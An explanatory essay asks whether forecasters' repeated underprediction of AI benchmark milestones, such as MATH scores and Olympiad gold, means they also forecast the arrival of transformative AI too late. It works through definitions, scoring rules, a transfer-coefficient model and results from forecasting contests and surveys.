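# Whether underpredicted AI benchmark milestones imply underpredicted arrival of transformative AI

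## What was forecast, and what transformative AI means

Transformative artificial intelligence (AI) is AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Many people have forecast when it will arrive, but nobody can check most of these forecasts yet because the predicted dates are still in the future. Forecasters do have a record on smaller questions. Since 2021, several groups have predicted when AI systems would reach particular scores on standard tests, and the systems have often reached them sooner than the groups expected. Forecasters may therefore be predicting transformative AI too late as well, but whether that follows depends a good deal on which questions they answered. "Transformative AI" also has at least two meanings, and the dates for each could be decades apart.

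### Benchmarks, milestones and forecasts

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced a typical one, with 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions. In one problem, the solver must count the different pairs of marbles Tom can choose from one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow marbles. The answer is 7, because there is one yellow pair and there are six pairs of two different colours. A program compares only the system's final answer with the stored one, so a system that reaches 7 by bad reasoning still gets full marks. When the benchmark came out, the best model scored 6.9%. On a sample of 20 problems, a student who did not like mathematics got 40% and a three-time gold medallist at the International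 Mathematical Olympiad got 90%.

A benchmark milestone is a stated score or result whose date people can try to predict, such as half marks on MATH or a gold-medal performance at the Olympiad. Some of the most closely watched milestones use the time horizon, a measure from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in hours of a skilled human's work, at which an AI system succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. To find it, METR collects human completion times for more than a hundred software tasks, fits a curve relating each system's success rate to those times, and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

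Forecasters usually spread the probability of a milestone over many dates. A forecaster's median is the date they think the milestone is as likely to come before as after. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the milestone was an 80% time horizon of eight hours or more. The median expert saw even odds of reaching it by 2030, the median superforecaster (a generalist forecaster with an exceptional measured record of accuracy) by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037. Forecasters may also give a range, such as the years by which they see a 25% and a 75% chance, or answer a yes-or-no question with one probability.

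Once the outcome is known, a scoring rule turns the forecast into a number. The usual choice is the logarithmic score, which for a yes-or-no question is

score = ln(*p*),

where *p* is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Certainty in the right answer earns 0, and everything else is negative. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, from a website that collects and scores forecasts, illustrates the rule with the question of whether a fair die will land on six. A forecaster who gives the true chance, about 17%, averages −0.45 over the six possible rolls. Shading the forecast down to 5% lowers the average to −0.54, and raising it to 30% lowers it to −0.51. Honesty pays best, which is what statisticians mean when they call a scoring rule proper. The rule is also harsh on false confidence. Moving from 99% to 99.9% gains a forecaster 0.009 if the event happens and costs 2.3 if it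 does not.

When the forecast is a date, the probability density at the true date takes the place of *p*. Suppose one forecaster spreads belief evenly over ten years and another over five, and the event falls within both spans. The first has a density of 0.1 per year and scores ln(0.1), or −2.3; the second has a density of 0.2 and scores −1.6. If the event had fallen outside the second forecaster's five years, the density would be zero and the score minus infinity. Metaculus prevents this by adding a small constant to every forecast.

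These scores measure accuracy but not the direction of the error, so a forecaster can earn the same poor score by being three years late or three years early. Learning about transformative AI from past misses requires knowing the direction too. An underprediction is a forecast that put an outcome later or lower than it turned out to be, and an overprediction is the reverse. A single underprediction is weak evidence of bias, since even a forecaster with perfect judgement should see half of all events arrive before the median date. If the questions were independent, the chance of that forecaster seeing ten early arrivals out of ten would be 1 in 1,024. But benchmark questions are not independent, because one strong new model can pass several milestones in the same month. Ten misses may therefore amount to two or three separate surprises.

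### Two meanings of "transformative"

Holden Karnofsky set out the term "transformative AI" in 2016 for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation now called Coefficient Giving. He defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Readers kept taking this to mean something smaller than he intended. To correct them, Luke Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*. On these measures, the change that followed the Industrial Revolution is much larger than any that accompanied the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. It is also larger than the changes of the second and third industrial revolutions, so AI that mattered only about as much as one of those would not count as transformative.

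In the economic sense of the term, AI counts as transformative once it has changed output, growth or work on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Because that comparison leaves so much to judgement, several authors use a rate of growth instead. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, chose 30% a year for gross world product, the value of everything the world's economy produces in a year. World product has grown by about 3% a year since 1900 and doubles every 20 to 30 years; at 30% it would double every two to three. Davidson also reports that Ajeya Cotra, a colleague who forecast the arrival of transformative AI, used the term for AI that drives growth to between 20% and 30% a year. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) sets a stricter test, requiring world product to exceed 130% of its highest value in any earlier year, so that a rebound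 after a disaster doesn't count.

Other thresholds are lower. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) defines the term by productivity growth. The threshold is at least three to five times the historical average, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). If productivity normally grew by 1% a year, 3% would be enough. Two forecasters who both use an economic definition and expect the same future could still give very different dates if they used different thresholds.

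In the capability sense, AI is transformative once it can do nearly all the work that such a change would require, whether or not anyone has put it to that work. Karnofsky's 2016 post also includes this sense, in a second, more detailed definition. AI would meet that definition if, for example, it could do the tasks of most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or of jobs accounting for more than half of all wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people. Karnofsky thought that AI of this kind would quite likely bring about such a change, but added that neither definition strictly implies the other. The Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI*, a wiki entry on a discussion site for AI safety researchers, uses "transformative AI" for effects and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for what a system can do, but many forecasts of "transformative AI" are forecasts of a capability.

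The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey gives a precise example of the capability sense. To count as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of that occupation's useful non-physical tasks. Running the system may cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The definition does not specify how many firms must use the system. The panel forecast whether, and in what year, more than half of its members would agree that AGI existed, rather than forecasting AGI's arrival directly.

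The median expert saw an 80% chance of that before 2100. If it happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The "if" is easy to drop when quoting the 2050 date. The remaining 20% covers arrival after 2100 or never, so the overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), which is between 2050 and 2065. This is a rough estimate because it combines medians from two separate questions.

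Small changes in wording can greatly change a capability forecast. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. Some estimated when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated the same for every *occupation*, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. Grace and colleagues asked both groups to consider feasibility, not adoption. They could not explain the gap of about 70 years, but suspected that some respondents had considered adoption anyway when thinking about whole occupations.

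### How far apart the two dates could be

A capable technology can take decades to spread. Davidson, for example, dates the electrification of factories and homes in Britain and the United States from 1880 to 1950. Muehlhauser allows for a similar delay with AI, explaining in a footnote that Open Philanthropy did not necessarily expect an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution within the coming decades, only a fair chance that AI would by then have made such an impact more or less inevitable.

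Suppose AI able to do nearly all work appears in 2035, and world economic growth first passes 30% in 2055. A forecast of transformative AI in 2045 would be ten years too late if the term refers to capability, and ten years too early if it refers to economic growth. Whether the forecast was an underprediction or an overprediction therefore depends on a definition the forecaster may never have stated.

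Forecasters distinguish between the two questions when they answer them side by side. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risk in 2022 and later surveyed the participants about AI. Rose Hadshar and the institute reported that superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, but only a 3.8% chance of a year in which world output exceeds 115% of its previous peak. The experts' figures were 25% and 16%. The superforecasters evidently thought that even if AGI came, it would most likely not bring such growth by 2070. These figures may overstate the gap between the two senses, because the survey's definition of AGI also included any AI that powered an equally profound transformation. Forecasters asked about capability alone would have given the same probabilities or lower ones.

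Transformative AI could arrive before AGI. Karnofsky meant the term to include systems that lack many human abilities but transform the economy through a few domains, such as scientific research. In the 2026 survey, experts gave an average 35% chance that AI's historical impact by 2040 would be at least as great as agriculture's. Their median answers on AGI imply only about a 20% chance by 2039. This comparison is rough because one figure is an average and the other comes from medians, and "impact" is a looser standard than growth. Still, many of these experts seem to think that AI could transform society before it can do nearly every desk job.

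### From a score to a changed economy

Between a benchmark milestone and an economic transformation lie several things that could each happen without the next:

1. An AI system reaches a given score.
2. The system has the general capability that the score suggests, and does comparably well on tasks outside the test.
3. It has job-level competence: it can carry a whole job to an employer's standard over weeks and months.
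4. Employers deploy such systems widely.
5. Output, growth or work changes on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

Benchmark forecasts concern only the first item. Transformative AI in the capability sense requires something like the third item across nearly all occupations, and in the economic sense it requires the fifth.

A benchmark score can rise without a matching rise in general capability. The most obvious cause is contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or answers. Even without contamination, a score covers only a narrow range of work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the time horizon, opens by acknowledging that "the real-world meaning of benchmark performance remains unclear". METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects time horizons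 across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

An AI that can do separate tasks may still not be able to do a whole job. METR says that an eight-hour time horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs. The time horizon is based on how long tasks take people with little background on the project, who are more like new hires than colleagues with five years' experience there. Most jobs also involve dealing with other people and producing results that a program can't grade, and METR found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks.

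Deployment lag is the time between a system being able to do some work and such systems widely doing it. Cost alone could cause a lag. A system four times as expensive as an employee would still qualify as AGI under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, but few employers would pay that much for work their current staff do well enough.

Wide deployment might still leave growth well short of an industrial revolution, because the rest of the output could be worth little without some task that AI cannot yet do. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, summarise work by the economist Ben Jones, who argues that physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption would hold back innovation even if machine intelligence were unlimited. They also describe a measurement problem raised by Diane Coyle and John Poquiz. Official output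 figures miss free digital goods and many improvements in quality, so a forecast tied to those figures could come true late, or never, even if the economy had already changed a great deal. People who accept every earlier step still disagree about how much all this matters. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection*, one debater gave a 65% chance of explosive growth once AI automates the vast majority of human tasks, and the other gave 10% to 20%.

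## The argument from benchmark misses, premise by premise

The case for moving the expected date of transformative AI forward rests on four premises:

1. Forecasters put benchmark milestones later than they came.
2. They did so because they underestimated AI progress in general.
3. The same underestimate enters their forecasts of transformative AI.
4. Nothing else in those forecasts errs the other way by as much.

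If all four premises are true, the best estimate for transformative AI is earlier than the date the forecasters give. The argument doesn't require a theory of how AI will change the economy, only knowledge of how late the forecasters' dates tend to be. A correction based on one group's errors doesn't apply to another group's forecasts, so it matters whose dates were too late.

### Whose forecasts were late

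Superforecasters expected several AI milestones later than they happened. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance in 2022 and experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Professional forecasters also underestimated progress in a contest that Jacob Steinhardt's research group opened in August 2021. They expected the best score on the MATH benchmark to be 12.7% by the end of June 2022, but it was 50.3% (Steinhardt 2022, *AI forecasting one year in*).

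Other forecasters expected AI to progress faster than it did. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), by the same authors, compares the scenario with events and finds that the world has moved about 70–90% as fast as they predicted. Their misses are a reason to make their dates later. Ryan Greenblatt made such a revision in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). At the start of 2025, he had thought AI might reach an eight-hour time horizon, at 50% success, within months. When it didn't, he cut his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

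Some groups had little error to correct. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* found the timing in an earlier survey of AI researchers about right overall. The argument is therefore strongest against the long forecasts of superforecasters and of experts who were also surprised.

### Why a milestone can come early

Forecasters may have predicted milestones too late because AI in general improved faster than they expected. The best-documented example is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, known as Bio Anchors. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train AGI and when developers could afford it, and got dates centred on the 2050s. Most people in the debate now expect AGI between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* attributes most of the difference to Cotra's assumption that better algorithms would make training about 30%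 more efficient each year. Later measurements put the gain at about 200%.

Cotra had started from a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68% a year. She then lowered this figure, partly because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative system. People who distrust benchmarks recommend the same discount, and in this case it made the estimate worse. The discount accounts for a little under a third of the shortfall on a logarithmic scale. The larger problem was that matching a 2012 system had become easy, with few improvements left to find, while algorithms at the frontier were improving much faster. AGI has not arrived, so nobody can yet confirm that the 2050s were too late. But the estimate of algorithmic progress was too low, and such progress both raises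 benchmark scores and brings AGI closer.

Progress may also have sped up after people made their forecasts. The research organisation Epoch AI found in *Have AI capabilities accelerated* that three of four measures had risen faster than a single straight trend from 2023 would imply. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. This could help explain why forecasters in 2022 missed the Olympiad result, but it can't explain the miss on MATH in June 2022, which came before reasoning models. The two misses may therefore have different causes, even though both were in mathematics.

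If forecasters underestimate general AI progress, their forecasts of AI capabilities would probably be too low as well. Their economic forecasts would probably be too low for the same reason only to the extent that AI capability, rather than something else, limits AI's economic impact.

Developers can also raise a score by working on the test. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people. Some expected rapid gains on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, because laboratories optimise their models for it. They allowed too much for this, and the median forecast of 88% was above the eventual 81%. Eli Lifland made the opposite mistake in the 2021 contest. In *Personal forecasting retrospective* (2022), he says he underestimated how many easy improvements researchers would find once GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had drawn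 attention to the field. Effort spent on one test has little bearing on the economy, but when money and researchers surge into the whole field, developers can direct them to accounting or customer service as readily as to mathematics.

Sometimes a benchmark is easier than it looked. Researchers had tried few systems on MATH when people forecast scores on it, and one reader of Steinhardt's post argued that a low score from so few attempts should have left forecasters very unsure. The reader compared MATH to LAMBADA, a language benchmark on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

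The 2025 Olympiad was also unusually easy. It normally has two hard problems, but Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that five of the six that year were easy to medium by the ratings of Evan Chen, who coaches the US team. That had happened only once before since 2000. AI systems had already solved harder problems than those five, and none solved the sixth. With a more typical set of problems, the same systems might have missed gold, and the forecasters would have looked less wrong. Before the contest, Epoch's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* had warned against focusing on the colour of the medal.

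An easy exam paper helps to explain when the medal came, but not the earlier miss on MATH, where the score in June 2022 was about four times the forecast. So forecasters did underestimate AI's progress in mathematics, even if the medal itself was weak evidence that they did.

If forecasters habitually overestimate the difficulty of whatever AI has not yet done, they would overestimate the difficulty of jobs as well. Without that habit, one test proving easier than they expected is no reason to expect the economy to change sooner. The obvious objection to assuming the habit is self-driving cars, since forecasters thought driving would be easier for machines than it was.

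Forecasters can also miss simply because they are cautious. Most hesitate to put much probability on an extreme outcome, and on most questions they are right to. The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament did no better than assuming nothing would change. Part of the caution in Steinhardt's contest was artificial, because the website limited how widely people could spread their probability on some questions. But Steinhardt also paid a well-regarded forecasting group, Samotsvety, for a forecast without that limit. The score that models reached on MATH in 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026, so the limit was not the main problem.

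Forecasters' caution probably carries over to economic forecasts. Someone reluctant to predict that a test score will quadruple in a year will be at least as reluctant to predict that world growth will rise from 3% to 30%. It is less clear whether that caution would again be a mistake, since growth has stayed near 3% for more than a century, while MATH was a few months old when the forecasts were made.

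Some misses have little to do with AI's abilities. Forecasters in the 2025 survey predicted a best score of 62% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, but it reached 82%. Many of them had expected laboratories to avoid publishing high scores that would attract scrutiny.

One way to tell these causes apart is to check whether progress was faster than expected everywhere. In Steinhardt's contest, scores rose much faster than forecast on MATH and on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and somewhat faster on a test of video understanding. But they rose more slowly than forecast on a test of whether image-recognition systems can cope with pictures altered to fool them. The forecasters had underestimated what AI could do at its best and overestimated how well it would resist attempts to fool it. Employers need AI to be both capable and hard to fool, so these forecasters could have been badly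 wrong about MATH and still roughly right about when AI would be fit for a job.

### How much of an error carries over

If forecasters did underestimate general progress, how far they should move their date for transformative AI depends on how much that date has in common with their benchmark forecasts. The two are at least somewhat related, since people in the 2025 survey who expected that before 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than workers also gave higher benchmark forecasts.

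Formal models show the effect of a shared input. Tom Davidson's 2023 model predicted AI capable of automating the whole economy around 2040. It assumed that effective computation, which counts both the computing power used in training and the efficiency of the algorithms, would multiply by about 2.5 each year. *Takeoff speeds update* raised this factor to about 12, in line with Epoch AI's measurements, which moved the date to late 2034. A higher estimate of what AI could already automate brought it to about 2030. Both revised dates are for the capability itself and exclude the time employers would take to use it.

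Most forecasters do not use a model whose inputs anyone can correct, so the link has to be statistical. Take the error of a forecast to be the natural logarithm of the actual waiting time divided by the forecast waiting time. An event that comes on time has an error of 0, and one that comes early has a negative error. Logarithms make errors proportional, so that waiting 3 years instead of 12 is the same size of mistake as waiting 10 instead of 40. If there was no reason to expect a bias in either direction beforehand, the best straight-line estimate is

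expected error on transformative AI = β × error on the benchmark,

where

β = correlation between the two errors × (spread of transformative-AI errors ÷ spread of benchmark errors).

The transfer coefficient, β, is the correlation between errors about transformative AI and errors about benchmarks, multiplied by the ratio of their standard deviations. A high correlation is therefore not enough for a high β. If the correlation is 0.5 and the standard deviation of errors about transformative AI is 0.6 times that of errors about benchmarks, β is 0.3. If it is twice as large, β is 1. Nobody can measure the correlation or the ratio directly, because no forecast of transformative AI has yet come true, so estimates have to rely on economic questions that already have answers.

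Suppose a forecaster said a milestone was 12 years away and transformative AI was 40 years away, but the milestone took 3 years. The corrected wait for transformative AI is then 40 × (3/12)^β years.

| Transfer coefficient (β) | Corrected wait from the date of the forecast | Years left when the milestone is reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (full transfer) | 10 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 17 |
| 0.3 | 26 | 23 |
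| 0.1 | 35 | 32 |
| 0 (no transfer) | 40 | 37 |

The same miss can therefore leave 7 years or 37 until transformative AI, depending on β. Without some idea of β, we can infer almost nothing about the arrival date from benchmark misses.

The 40 years in this example must be the forecast made before the surprise. Many forecasters have since revised their dates. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord cites a graph in which the average predicted wait for AGI on Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about 5 over five years. Dividing that 5-year forecast by four because of the same benchmark misses would count those misses twice.

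Lifland's revisions after the MATH result give a rough idea of the β that one careful forecaster had in mind. He moved his median for Olympiad gold from 2047 to 2033, which was still eight years too late, and his median for transformative AI from about 2060 to about 2050. Counted from 2022, the first wait fell from 25 years to 11 and the second from 38 to 28. The logarithm of the second wait therefore fell about 0.37 times as much as that of the first. The part due to benchmarks must be smaller than 0.37, because Lifland gave other reasons for the second change, including the work of another forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo. He also called his method of turning benchmark news into dates "very brittle".

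Cotra made a smaller adjustment in 2026. In January, her median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March, she expected more than 100 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Her probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of the year was 10% in both months. Other forecasters had told her in the meantime that 10% seemed a bit high, and the news made it seem about right to her again. But she thought full automation would also take research judgement and creativity, in which AI still appeared to be worse than human researchers.

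### Why ten misses may count as one

A long list of misses is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because one strong model can pass several milestones at once. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, compared 39 models on a set of benchmarks and found that, among eight of the benchmarks, all 28 pairs were positively correlated. Epoch's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analysed similar data and found one large common factor and a second that was hard to distinguish from noise. A forecaster who misjudges how fast the common factor will grow is likely to miss on most benchmarks at once.

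Suppose that three milestones were each forecast 12 years away and each took 3, and that β for any one of them alone is 0.3. If the three errors are independent of one another, their effects add up. The combined coefficient is 0.9, and the corrected wait for transformative AI falls from 40 years to between 11 and 12. If the errors have a correlation *r* with one another, the combined coefficient for *n* equal misses is

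*n*β ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With *r* at 0.73, three misses give a coefficient of 0.37 and a wait of 24 years, compared with 26 for a single miss. Ten misses would shorten the wait only to 23 years. The 0.73 is borrowed for illustration and describes models' scores, not forecasters' errors. Epoch warns that comparing old models with new ones pushes it up, because new models are better at almost everything. If forecasters' errors are less closely related than that, additional misses would shorten the wait by more.

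Benchmark misses that share a cause provide fewer independent pieces of evidence, but they may be the most relevant to transformative AI. If ten tests were each easy for a different reason, the ten misses would be independent, but β would be close to zero for all of them. If all ten milestones came early because AI was improving faster than anyone thought, the misses would be close to a single observation of something that transformative AI also depends on.

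### What might err the other way

A forecast of transformative AI in the economic sense also includes a guess about deployment lag. If forecasters predicted the capability ten years too late but underestimated the lag by ten years, their date for economic transformation would still be right.

Some evidence suggests optimism of this kind. The people who underestimated AI in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament overestimated green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air a year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million and 0.60 million respectively. These technologies need factories, investment and customers, as an economic transformation would. However, they are only two examples, and software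 spreads more easily than chemical plants.

Some economic forecasts about AI have been too low. Epoch AI reports that the 2025 survey's median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of three leading AI companies was $16 billion, while the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The predictions in *AI 2027* erred in both directions. According to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, OpenAI's revenue was slightly above the forecast, at about $20 billion against $18 billion, while the score on SWE-bench Verified was below the forecast. Lowering the revenue forecast to reflect that coding score would have made it less accurate.

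The fourth premise is easier to defend if transformative AI is defined by capability, because the forecast then leaves out adoption. But forecasters must still account for the step from good benchmark scores to job-level competence, and they could be too optimistic about it.

### Three positions on transfer

Some people think that errors in benchmark forecasts carry over directly to forecasts of transformative AI. A reader of Lifland's retrospective argued that because all the forecasts had underestimated progress, human-level AI would probably also come sooner than expected. The reader didn't say how much sooner, so this is a claim about direction more than size. Bio Anchors is the best evidence for it, because correcting one underestimated input moves its date for AGI by many years. Lifland agreed that the misses mattered but did not want to rely on a few data points. An earlier analysis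 of AI questions on Metaculus had found weak evidence that forecasters expected *more* progress than occurred. Lifland thought MATH and MMLU were more relevant than the average question in that analysis, but not by enough to outweigh it.

Others think that errors in benchmark forecasts carry over only weakly to forecasts of transformative AI, because test scores and economic change have different causes. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu made this case in the podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. They compared AI to horsepower in the Industrial Revolution, which was necessary but arrived alongside changes in farming, transport, law, finance and where people lived. Very capable AI would likewise be one of many parts of a transformation. On this view, a forecaster can consistently expect rapid progress on benchmarks and a long wait for transformative AI. Epoch AI describes this as a crucial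 difference between Erdil and Lifland, who disagreed less about future scores than about what the scores meant. In the 2025 survey, people with long timelines forecast the year's results about as well as people with short ones. Someone who predicted the scores correctly could still expect economic transformation too late, but correcting that date would take an argument other than benchmark misses.

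The remaining position is that errors transfer mainly through the automation of AI research. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* focuses on the "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply. One of its two methods starts with a forecast of when AI will reach top scores on RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning research tasks, and then adds the estimated time needed to close the remaining gaps. *Timelines Forecast* predicts that a superhuman coder would speed up AI progress substantially. If that is right, a forecaster who predicts too late a date for automated research engineering will also predict too late a date for any advance that faster research brings forward.

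Greenblatt reasoned similarly after his own underprediction. He had expected AI's time horizon on software tasks that are easy to check to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but it was around 20 times as long. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he concluded that AI was further along than he had thought, and that it would also improve faster because it was more useful to AI researchers.

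On this view, β should be high for tests of software and research engineering and lower for the Olympiad. The view also requires the tested skills to be the ones that limit research. The first mistake Ord lists in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* is assuming that AI research is just hill-climbing, meaning steadily improving a measured score. If progress also depends on choosing which score to improve, AI could pass every coding milestone early and still speed up research much less than its scores suggest.

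## How far forecasters missed on benchmarks

The first premise, that forecasters expected benchmark milestones later than they came, is the easiest of the four to check, because forecasters in several contests predicted scores for dates that have now passed. Some were badly wrong, mainly about mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Others who answered the same questions were about right, and a few predicted scores that were too high.

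### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group asked forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that pays for accurate forecasts, to predict the best score on four benchmarks on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The forecasters could not earn much, because each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000 for all four years, or about $20 per person per question. The benchmarks were MATH; MMLU; Something Something v2, which tests whether a system can recognise what is happening in a short video; and a robustness test that uses small pictures from the CIFAR-10 dataset, altered to fool the system.

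| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results on MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% confidence intervals. The results on the other two benchmarks fell within the intervals, one slightly above the forecast and one slightly below.

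These are errors in scores, but the argument about transformative AI depends on errors in dates. We can calculate the date error for MATH because the same forecasters expected scores of 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. They therefore expected a score of 50% nearly four years after the contest opened, but a model reached it after ten and a half months. The wait was a little under a quarter as long as they had expected, an error of about −1.5 on the logarithmic scale used earlier.

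The size of the 2022 miss was partly luck. Minerva, which set the MATH record, came out on the day the question closed. A day earlier, the best score was about 7%, so the 12.7% forecast would have been too high. But the forecasts for later years would have been far too low whichever day Minerva came out.

Hypermind's forecasters could then learn from the first year. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compared their forecasts for June 2023, which closed in August 2022, with forecasts that Steinhardt and the Metaculus community made in July 2022. The best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. The Hypermind forecast for MATH was good, but the MMLU result was again far outside the predicted range. In July 2022, Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had estimated that just combining two existing methods would give 74.2%.

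Steinhardt slightly overpredicted MATH and slightly underpredicted MMLU, and the Metaculus community was a little more accurate. So it was possible to forecast these scores a year ahead from public information. Hypermind's second miss on MMLU had at least as much to do with who was forecasting as with the difficulty of forecasting AI.

One participant thought Hypermind's traders were less informed than other forecasters, and reported staying out of the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's score many months before the public did. This suggests that forecasters missed partly because they lacked unpublished results. People who rely on published results are always somewhat behind the laboratories, so when they forecast next year's best score, they are partly guessing how well existing models perform.

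Whether a small error is an overprediction or an underprediction can depend on the contest's rules. The paper that set the 2023 record on MATH also described a method that added about 10 percentage points, but the contest excluded it for using disallowed training data. If the method had counted, Steinhardt's slight overprediction would probably have become an underprediction.

### The 2022 tournament

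The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was a broader test. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They worked through four stages, and the organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and arguments that improved other people's forecasts. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 of the 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

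Four of the outcomes concerned AI benchmarks. Besides MATH, MMLU and the Mathematical Olympiad, the organisers asked about QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long passages. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability that each group gave to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
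| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If each figure is the chance a group gave to a result at least as good as the actual one, a well-calibrated group's figures would average about 50% over many unrelated questions. By that standard, the experts were too pessimistic and the superforecasters much more so. Four related questions are too few to determine exactly how biased either group was.

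Steinhardt suggests that the experts may have done better than the superforecasters at first simply because they had heard about Minerva in time. In their first forecasts, made around July 2022, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best score on MATH would exceed 55% in 2024, although Minerva had just reached 50%. They had raised their forecasts a good deal by October. One participant cited the first-year results of Steinhardt's contest and took them "as a warning to not underestimate future progress". Knowing about the earlier miss did not fully correct the group's final forecasts, which were still too low.

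Hadshar and the institute found that the participants also expected AI spending and algorithmic efficiency to grow much more slowly than Epoch AI estimated. Superforecasters expected better algorithms to make training about 1.2 to 1.6 times as efficient each year, and experts about 1.4 to 1.7 times, while Epoch's range was 1.6 to 4.5 times. Superforecasters expected spending to grow 6% to 11% a year and experts 6% to 20%, while Epoch's range was 34% to 91%. These low forecasts are some of the better evidence for the second premise, that forecasters missed on benchmarks because they underestimated AI progress in general. Someone who expects little growth in spending or efficiency should expect slow progress on almost any test.

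In 2023, the blog Planned Obsolescence pointed out that both the experts and the superforecasters expected the most expensive training run in 2030 to cost only about $100 million to $180 million. Epoch put the figure for 2023 at $60 million, and even at Epoch's lowest growth rate, the cost would pass $180 million in about four years. A reader found that the experts had started with much higher figures and lowered them after discussion with the superforecasters. The discussion seems to have made the experts' forecasts on this question worse.

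The superforecasters did poorly on AI, but across the 38 questions they were about as accurate as the experts, and both groups were far more accurate than educated members of the public. Individuals in both groups still failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but it did not clearly beat the trend rule.

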